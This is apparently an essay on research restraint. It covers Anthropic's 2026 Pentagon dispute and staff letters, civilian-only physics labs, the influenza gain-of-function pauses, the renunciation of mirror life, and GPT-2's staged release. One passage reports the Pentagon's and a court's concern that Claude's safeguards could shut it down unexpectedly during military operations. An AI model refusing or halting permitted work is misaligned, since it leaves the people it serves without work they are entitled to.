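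Amodei argues that the law on surveillance has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepts that full autonomy in weapons may prove critical for national defence, but thinks current models are too unreliable for it. He says the Pentagon turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. Parnas made a similar but stronger argument about missile defence. He thought no amount of testing would be enough, whereas Anthropic's objection would disappear if the models became reliable and the armed forces supervised them properly.

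In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused on 26 February, saying that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either exception it wanted, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign companies. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

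The Pentagon's strongest argument was that the safeguards built into Claude could stop a soldier in the middle of an operation, possibly by mistake. Anthropic had added these safeguards as well as writing its limits into the contract, which could not itself interrupt an operation, according to Fortune (2026). A federal appeals court in Washington found the argument persuasive. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also rejected the claim that Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its opinions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had said in February that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had never hindered the armed forces' use of Claude.

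A month earlier, a different court had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under another law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company.

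On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but they disagree about whether it may also cut a company off from other customers as punishment for refusing its terms.

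Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is a litigant's estimate, but even a much smaller loss would discourage other companies from refusing. The refusal also didn't keep advanced AI out of the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

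### The staff letters of 2026

On the day Anthropic refused, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, as The Decoder reports. The organisers were not affiliated with any AI company and checked that every signatory was a current employee, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the number of signatories at nearly a thousand.

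The companies split within two days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 27 February that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed its own agreement, which allowed "all lawful use". Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman replied, apparently referring to Anthropic, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

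OpenAI said its contract protected the same two limits by other means. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that, before signing, the company wanted researchers with security clearances to watch how the military used its models, and wanted to keep the models in the cloud so that nobody could install one in a weapon. Keeping models in the cloud is easier to enforce than a promise, but a model there can still choose targets and send them to a weapon elsewhere.

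Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The letter contributed to the pressure on OpenAI, though nobody can tell how much. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American science and industry.

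Google's own staff had less success. On 27 April more than 600 of them, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They opposed all classified work, rather than just two uses of it, because the company cannot see what its customer is doing on a secret network.

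The next day The Information reported that Google had signed a contract for "any lawful government purpose", according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. The contract says that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google has to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use. OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee somewhat more, although OpenAI had published only part of it.

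This makes it hard to say whether Google DeepMind has kept its 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon uses Google's Gemini models in these weapons, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on a drone. But Google has given up any power to prevent the Pentagon from using them this way. Its spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said the company was proud to support national security and remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" about what AI should not be used for, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

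Google's employees stopped Maven in 2018 but failed eight years later, when they were in a weaker position. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. The April letter also drew fewer signatures, about a thousand compared with several thousand in 2018. By April 2026, executives could also point to competitors that had already signed contracts, and to Anthropic as an example of what might happen to a company that refused.

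The letter seems to have changed nothing in the contract, but it helped lead to further demands from staff. In May 2026 unionising DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to restore its old weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Fortune (2026). The last demand is the most modest and perhaps the most useful, because a company can cancel a pledge whenever it likes, while an employee with a contractual right to refuse wouldn't have to persuade management each time.

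### What AI professionals think

AI researchers as a group have never rejected military work. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to working on other military uses, particularly logistics. A year later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that most of the American AI professionals it surveyed were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects, and were more willing to work on such projects if they had a humanitarian purpose.

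Executives may be keener on military work than their staff. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer and were put off mainly by its slow and rigid purchasing rules. All three surveys predate the disputes of 2026, so opinion may have moved in either direction since.

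### The case for defence work and the case for refusal

Supporters of defence work can point to Ukraine, which depends on partly autonomous weapons to resist an invasion. Refusing to help a country in that position doesn't stop the war and may help the aggressor win it. Refusal also tends to remove the people who worry most about military AI from the work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a scholar at the US Army War College, regard military AI as dangerous but want researchers to engage with the armed forces. For example, a targeting system trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and an officer who has never trained a model may not know to test for that. Several militaries have said they lack this expertise.

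In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that researchers should refuse military money because it draws them into weapons development even when nobody asks them to build a weapon. They cite a study of the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, which found that some "basic research" programmes judged applicants partly on whether they would form long-term relationships with the department or train students for the defence workforce. Researchers could tell themselves that their work had no particular application, although the funder had one in mind.

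The money is also becoming harder to avoid. The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023, when it reached 95% of the federal total for AI. Potential value includes money the government may never spend, so these figures probably exaggerate the military share. Still, the trend is clear, and The Next Web reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend replacing military funding with civilian grants and money from foundations and professional societies. They admit that this is much easier for a tenured professor than for a doctoral student on a visa.

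Their argument is strong on influence but weaker on consequences. It starts from the belief that every killing is an irreparable harm, which offers little guidance to an engineer whose city is under bombardment. The argument for engagement has a different weakness, because it depends on researchers being able to see how the armed forces use their work and to object if necessary. That is plausible for a team helping to test a particular air-defence system, but much less so for someone improving a general-purpose model that then goes onto a classified network under an "any lawful use" contract.

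### Gains and losses for civilian research

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best example of a civilian institution that benefits from staying out of military work. Its founding convention says it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results. About 12,000 visiting researchers from more than 100 countries use it, and it has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States. John Ellis, a physicist who contributed to the study by Altmann and colleagues, thinks that avoiding any military association was essential to this. He is probably right, though it also helps that research on subjects such as the Higgs boson has little military use.

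CERN has lost some potential partners because of the rule. Ellis recalls visiting a research group with one of CERN's directors to discuss working together, and the talks ended abruptly when their hosts mentioned military lasers. On another occasion CERN turned down an institute that worked on ballistic missiles. Any civilian physicists at those places lost the chance to work with CERN through no fault of their own. CERN has reached a compromise with some other institutes, which keep their military groups behind a fence while CERN works only with the people outside it.

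In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether limiting it to civilian research was still appropriate, and opponents of a change soon started a petition. Alexander Glazov, a physicist there, expects that military projects would restrict access to the site, conflict with open publication and frighten off foreign partners. He points out that Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, a giant X-ray laser that DESY operates. He also warns that military projects would attract hackers and could make the laboratory, which is in the middle of a large city, a legitimate target in a war. Staff who chose DESY because it was civilian would have to accept the change or leave.

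These are predictions, and recent events count against the one about collaboration. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, DESY banned joint publications with Russian institutions, and CERN let its agreements with them expire in 2024, although both laboratories were still entirely civilian. A civil clause can remove one reason for governments and partners to withdraw, but it can't stop a war from ending a collaboration. The danger of attack is also hard to estimate, but putting military research on a separate site, as Glazov suggests, would reduce it at fairly low cost.

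Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI research to suffer in similar ways. Civilian and military AI are so closely related that governments may restrict publications, foreign travel and international collaboration to keep an advantage. Governments already control exports of AI hardware. A laboratory that refused military contracts would still be subject to such rules if its published work were useful to an army, as openly shared drone software often is.

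Refusing military money may also cost universities more as public funding moves towards defence. Altmann and colleagues, who favour civil clauses, concede that dropping them might solve an institution's short-term funding problem. The European Union now plans to invest in dual-use technology through its main innovation fund, and Germany's university rectors have warned that this could take money away from civilian research. If so, a university with a civil clause would have a smaller civilian budget to draw on and couldn't apply for the diverted money.

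The Anthropic dispute also put some civilian users at risk of losing access to Claude. The US National Laboratories, which do a great deal of energy, climate and medical research alongside their work on nuclear weapons, were using it. A government-wide ban would have taken it away from the scientists doing this research, who had no part in the dispute over drones and surveillance.

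## Biologists pause influenza experiments and renounce mirror life, 2012 to 2026

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed not to make a certain kind of virus for 60 days. They considered the work safe and useful, but stopped because many other people, including many biologists, were afraid of it. Unlike Google's employees, they did not object to their funders. In 2024 and 2025, another group of biologists renounced making living cells from mirror-image molecules, which nobody could yet do.

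The influenza pause began after two teams had done the disputed experiments. In 2014 the US government started its own, much broader pause, and most of the evidence of harm to other research dates from that period.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve this ability in nature and start a pandemic. Critics worried that a terrorist might copy the work, or that an infected laboratory worker might carry the virus home. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, as Schmidt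 notes in *Gain-of-function research* (2021), so the altered virus may have been less deadly than the original.

In late 2011 US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the two draft papers. The board, which could only give advice, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to misuse them. The journals were willing to do so if scientists with a good reason could still obtain those details.

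The board met again in March 2012 and reversed its position. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, argued for full publication, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. Members voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

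The board's first recommendation had depended on a system of controlled access, but nobody had one ready. By the March meeting, Undark reports, redaction was no longer realistic, and the members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Some who would have preferred partial publication may therefore have voted to publish in full. A year later, Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP, still thought that scientists and health officials had not tried every way of limiting the details to people who needed them.

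### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

The researchers announced their pause in a letter on 20 January 2012, between the board's two decisions. It covered H5N1 research "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals", and experiments with live viruses "already shown to be transmissible in ferrets". CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes the letter at length. The letter did not mention delaying the two papers, and its wording still allowed researchers to track H5N1 in birds or study how it makes people ill.

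The pause was voluntary, but the signatories were under pressure. Fouchier admitted that he and the other organisers feared a government might stop the work. Paul Keim, then chairman of the advisory board, had also promoted a pause. The NIH, the CDC and other US agencies promised to observe it too, so a signatory with an American grant could not easily have resumed the experiments early.

The letter set a time limit but no other condition for resuming. In February, a meeting called by the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. By October, three of the organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, thought that some countries had done so. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, they argued that researchers in those countries should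 resume and that others should wait. They considered it unreasonable to hold everyone back until the last government had decided.

On 23 January 2013, forty researchers declared the pause over on those terms. The Dutch government's advisers had confirmed that Fouchier's laboratory conditions were adequate, while Canada allowed the work only at the highest level of containment. Japan and the United States were still deciding. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his research that the NIH did not fund, but Kawaoka had to wait, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013).

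The pause led to some lasting rules. In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a review, above the level of the funding agency, for H5N1 experiments of this type. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method would answer the question. Epstein traces all later US policy on such research to this framework.

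Nobody used the year to make an independent estimate of the risks and benefits, as *Nature* acknowledged in an editorial when the pause ended. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the ending "premature and irresponsible". He complained that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the official meetings, and that a broader discussion like the one at Asilomar had never taken place. He had a point, because the signatories had promised to explain the benefits of their research and had assumed in their letter that it was worth doing.

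### The US government's pause

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories reported several safety lapses. Dozens of CDC employees may have come into contact with live anthrax, someone found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC shipped out a mild bird flu sample that it had accidentally contaminated with H5N1. These incidents weakened the argument that good laboratories don't have accidents, although none involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous.

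The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to cut back on creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks objectively. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. Hundreds of people signed each statement.

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on two coronaviruses, the ones that cause the lung diseases SARS and MERS. The funding pause was much broader than the one the researchers had chosen for themselves:

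| | Researchers' pause, 2012 | Government's funding pause, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | H5N1 bird flu | All influenza viruses, SARS and MERS |
| Result to avoid | Easier spread between mammals | Easier airborne spread between mammals, or more severe disease in them |
| Planned length | 60 days | About a year |
| Actual length | 12 months | 38 months |

Officially, part of the second pause was also voluntary. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explains that the government stopped research under contract but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. Some recipients described the letters as "cease-and-desist" orders, according to KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Virologists who would soon need new NIH grants could hardly refuse the request, so it makes more sense to treat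 the whole pause as imposed.

The rule about more severe disease affected research that few people regarded as dangerous. MERS had recently appeared in the Middle East, and scientists had no rodent in which to test drugs against it. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at Fauci's institute, wanted to adapt the virus so that it would make mice ill, as her group had already done with SARS. The change would make the virus more harmful to a mammal, even if it was no worse for people. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, who was doing similar work, said he was probably making MERS more dangerous to mice, WFDD reported.

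Subbarao told the advisory board that the pause would stop her research during an outbreak. In December the NIH let MERS studies in mice go ahead (Root, 2014, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*), after a delay of about two months. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist who had welcomed the pause, agreed with the exemption.

Other researchers had to stop because of what looks like a mistake. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis said her letter covered projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses. In November HHS said such monitoring should continue unless it involved making viruses more dangerous.

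### How many projects stopped

Published figures for the affected research range from 14 to 21 and use different units. By November 2014, HHS had identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and it warned that the number could change. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, reported that letters about the pause went to at least 14 institutions, which held 18 grants or contracts between them. Schmidt's figure of 18 affected laboratories probably comes from the same list, although one laboratory can hold two grants. In December 2017, Collins said that 21 studies had been paused and that the NIH had eventually funded 10 of them as exceptions, as reported in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The other 11 never received an exemption.

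According to Epstein, only two of the frozen projects went through the new review that HHS introduced when the pause ended, and both passed after changes. The other nine apparently did not go through it, perhaps because researchers dropped or redesigned them, or because officials decided that the new rules did not cover them.

The affected work was a small part of the field. Fauci's institute alone had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. But the few scientists who did this work faced long interruptions. Between January 2012 and December 2017, those with US funding could do H5N1 transmission experiments without a special exemption for at most 20 of 71 months. Kawaoka wrote, "We will never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk'". He already had government approval for more of these experiments when the second pause began.

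### Harm to lower-risk research

The official totals leave out projects that stopped because of misunderstanding or excessive caution. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that one of his grants was on hold for a few months, although it concerned a flu strain he considered low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. He was not proposing to create a new virus, and he suspects the reviewers misunderstood his application.

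Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later she received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. The university's safety officers believed special federal controls applied to the viruses and brought the police to confiscate them. Then the FBI called, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed proper procedures. She now avoids such risks: "I don't need to hire a lawyer or have the FBI call me." The funding pause did not directly cause the incident, which Lakdawala blames on constant warnings to safety staff about people with bad intentions.

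Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, describes a slower effect, in which funders and reviewers change their expectations while the written rules stay the same. This is hardest on students, who can begin an acceptable project and find two or three years later that nobody wants to publish it.

The review that replaced the pause was also slow. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to the NIH in February 2022 to study why certain naturally occurring mutations helped the Covid virus spread. The team planned to use a weakened form of the virus. A panel of experts wanted to fund the project but sent it to the special review committee, whose members are anonymous. The team had no template to follow and spent hundreds of hours on the documents, which it submitted in January 2024. In July the committee turned the project down, partly because so much time had passed that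 the results might no longer be useful. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had voted on the two H5N1 papers, saw a description of the project. He couldn't say whether it needed the special review, but he was sure the review had taken too long.

Epstein found that the committee had considered only four proposals in seven years, and the one it rejected in 2024 is probably the anonymous scientist's. He contrasts this with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research of the kind the committee is supposed to review. Some of the 63 may work at the same place, but the gap is still very large. Safety staff may think the category is much wider than it is, which would help to explain experiences like Lakdawala's. Otherwise, most of the research escapes review, and the system delays a few conscientious applicants while missing most of the danger.

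Flu researchers have since argued that this caution weakened the response to a real outbreak. By December 2024, H5N1 had reached dairy cattle in 16 US states, and officials had linked 61 human infections to the outbreak. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* (Lowen, Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientists need to study viruses that could easily evolve from those in circulation to judge the danger. Lowen and colleagues say that conservative use of the rules and public hostility since Covid "prevent or deter" such studies. But they also list many other obstacles. Farmers are often unwilling to have their herds tested, very few secure laboratories can house a cow, and state governments are slow to release data. These obstacles probably mattered more than any limit on altering viruses for questions such as how far the virus had spread.

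The testimony comes from a small group, and its two sources are not independent. Lowen, Lakdawala and Pekosz all appear in Undark's article and co-wrote the 2025 paper with two signatories of the 2012 pause. Nobody seems to have counted the low-risk studies that stopped. The funding pause came with little warning, so it would suit the kind of comparison that economists made for stem cells, for example between American papers on seasonal flu and papers on respiratory viruses that the pause did not mention.

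### Lipsitch's case against the experiments

Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist, thinks researchers lose very little by giving up the riskiest experiments because those experiments have achieved very little. His doubts began with a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread around the world. It carried a mutation that had crippled a common flu strain when virologists inserted it in earlier experiments. As that strain kept evolving in nature, the same mutation eventually became an advantage. A laboratory result from one strain can therefore be misleading about another, and flu changes so quickly that a finding may be out of date before it is published.

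In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author used records of laboratory infections to argue that every such study carries a small but real risk of starting a pandemic. They also described safer methods that they thought could provide the same information. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the infection records and exaggerated the danger. Kawaoka said that the safer methods were not enough and that his own work had shown why countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist now at Johns Hopkins, told Schmidt that no other experiment could have proved that H5N1 can spread through the air among mammals.

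Lipsitch accepts part of this. He told Scientific American that some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious, "cannot be answered safely". This worried him, because the 2017 rules allowed a dangerous experiment if no safer one would answer the same question. A scientist could always satisfy that condition by choosing a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer.

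The remaining disagreement is about how much the answers are worth. Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary biologist, points out that the Covid virus appeared in Wuhan, where scientists had been studying related viruses, and that "nothing they did was useful in stopping it". This is a fair criticism of the claim that such research gives warning of pandemics, but less fair to the research as a whole, since Baric says similar methods helped him identify high-risk coronaviruses and test drugs against them.

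Lipsitch said in 2014 that he objected to creating new viruses that might start a pandemic, not to research on dangerous pathogens in general. His argument therefore does not justify stopping Brooke's and Pekosz's seasonal flu studies.

### US rules since the pause

In December 2017, HHS adopted rules that dropped the list of three viruses and covered the enhancement of any pathogen if the result was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people. Making a virus more harmful to mice no longer triggered review by itself. The rules also exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance. A policy issued in May 2024 removed those exemptions and extended the review to moderately severe diseases. It was due to take effect in May 2025. An executive order issued that month led to the stricter policy of July 2026.

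Epstein noticed that the 2024 policy covered modified pathogens and extinct ones that scientists might bring back, but not organisms designed from scratch. He suggested adding the word "novel" to cover these, and gave mirror organisms and pathogens designed with AI tools as examples.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. The amino acids in proteins, for example, are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with all these molecules reversed. Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in November 2026, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect them.

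Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without setting off the usual defences. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to eat them either. Most food has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some bacteria live on simple molecules that have no handedness, so mirror versions of them might not starve. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) noted that mirror versions of such cells might be dangerous if they got into the environment.

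In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, as first author, and also lists Inglesby and the microbiologist David Relman, who had both taken part in the argument over altered viruses. Some of the people most familiar with the idea had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers who helped found a network for building synthetic cells in 2018 recall starting work on a mirror cell at about the same time. Their position was much like Paul Berg's in 1971, except that they were many years away from being able to do the experiment.

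The 38 scientists opposed the creation of mirror organisms but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Mirror-image proteins could make good medicines because the body's enzymes fit ordinary proteins and break down mirror-image ones slowly. Such a drug isn't alive and can't multiply if it escapes.

Nearly 100 people signed a similar statement after the Asilomar anniversary conference of February 2025. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, quotes the statement's position that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This condition will be very hard to meet, because the most direct way to find out how a mirror bacterium behaves is to make one. Without making one, researchers would have to argue from models, separate mirror molecules and ordinary cells. The statement is therefore closer to a permanent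 renunciation than to the influenza pause, which had an end date from the start.

Few scientists have objected to that. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the Venter Institute and one of the 38, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea", according to BBC Science Focus. Some scientists want more than a statement and have been pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

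### Whether to stop at the mirror ribosome

It is harder to decide which of the earlier steps researchers should also give up. Much of the argument concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and builds proteins from them. Scientists can already make short mirror-image strands of DNA and RNA, but large and complex mirror molecules are still difficult to make. A mirror ribosome could make long mirror proteins in quantity, which would help drug developers, but a mirror bacterium would also need one to grow.

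Some researchers therefore want work to stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome. A laboratory could hardly make one by accident or without knowing what it was, whereas the influenza researchers had to guess what their altered viruses would do. Stopping there would also keep research well short of a living organism. If scientists forbade only the finished bacterium, they would be free to make every component, and the last step might then be fairly short.

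Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, is trying to build a mirror ribosome and opposes this limit. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) asks both sides to find common ground. He wants people to separate research on mirror molecules from "hypothetical scenarios in the distant future" (quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*). He hopes the research will lead to medicines and to mirror enzymes that could break down plastics. He also warns that some mirror molecules could be toxic, and that others might prove so useful that they end up as pollutants.

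Adamala told *Nature* that mirror life was not worth the risk and that she saw no benefit of mirror biology that people could not get in another way, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Zhu considers mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and a broad moratorium premature, while the researchers raising the alarm dispute how far off the danger is, describe more than one possible route to mirror life, and want limits on the research now.

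The participants whose remarks the National Academies recorded thought that mirror molecules offered large benefits and few risks, which supports Zhu. They also thought that an artificial cell, or even an ordinary synthetic ribosome, would be a major technical challenge. This supports Zhu's view that mirror life is a long way off, but it also strengthens the case for giving up his work. If a useful mirror ribosome is many years away, drug developers would lose little by postponing it, because they can keep making shorter mirror molecules chemically. Zhu's laboratory, however, would immediately lose one of its main projects.

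Adamala may be right that other methods could supply the same medicines, but nobody yet knows whether they could do so as cheaply. An agreed review before anyone completes a working mirror ribosome would probably hinder peaceful research less than a ban now, and would still leave time before a mirror bacterium became possible. The review would work only if Zhu took part. Few laboratories are attempting a mirror ribosome, so a promise from one of them would matter more than dozens of signatures from biologists who never planned to build one.

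### Has the narrow scope protected other research?

So far, it seems to have done so. Zhu objects to restrictions that others have proposed, and he has not said that any funder has stopped his work. American scientists were able to hold a meeting through the National Academies on possible uses of mirror molecules. The virologists, by contrast, reported frozen projects within days of the 2014 announcement.

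Timing explains part of the difference. No funded project was close to making mirror bacteria, so funders had very little to freeze. The biologists also had time to decide which research to protect, whereas NIH officials in 2014 had to apply a hastily written rule to experiments already under way. But the influenza researchers' own pause came after the disputed experiments and still seems to have done little harm to other research, which suggests that narrow wording helps even when it comes late.

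Restraint on mirror life has also been easy so far. Researchers give up little by renouncing an organism that nobody can make, and for the same reason nobody can show that the renunciation has prevented anything. Restraint will require more sacrifice if chemists get closer to making a mirror ribosome and drug companies start to depend on one.

Two developments suggest that the limits could widen. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has added mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk", according to The Biologist. The guidance is not a ban, but "mirror biology" is a broader term than "mirror life" and includes the molecules that the 38 scientists wanted to exempt. Pekosz lost time on seasonal flu research because reviewers apparently mistook it for something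 more dangerous. Reviewers could make the same mistake if they see the word "mirror" in an application to develop a harmless drug.

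## AI researchers withhold models, methods and data, 2018 to 2026

The biologists who renounced mirror life gave up something nobody could yet make, but AI researchers have more often had a finished model, program or dataset when they decided how much of it to publish. They most often withhold the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without telling its developers, who cannot take the copy back.

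In early 2018 AI researchers normally published their work openly, and those who withheld results usually did so to protect a commercial or scientific lead. That February, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked whether it might sometimes be right to "abstain from or merely delay publishing" for security reasons. Its 26 authors included staff of universities, the AI company OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The precedent it used was computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the developer first and publishes once the flaw is fixed.

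Brundage and colleagues left the report's question open but suggested several measures. Researchers could assess a paper's risks before publishing it, or share some results only with organisations they trusted. Developers could keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, which the report called "central access". Brundage and colleagues did not expect limits on access to code to work fully, because some people would ignore them and well-funded groups could steal what they wanted. They also warned that companies might cite misuse when their aim was to stay ahead of competitors, and asked anyone who withheld work to explain why publicly.

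### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later OpenAI, where several of the report's authors worked, tried this with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the three larger ones, the training code and the full dataset. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse.

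| Size (number of weights) | Release | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

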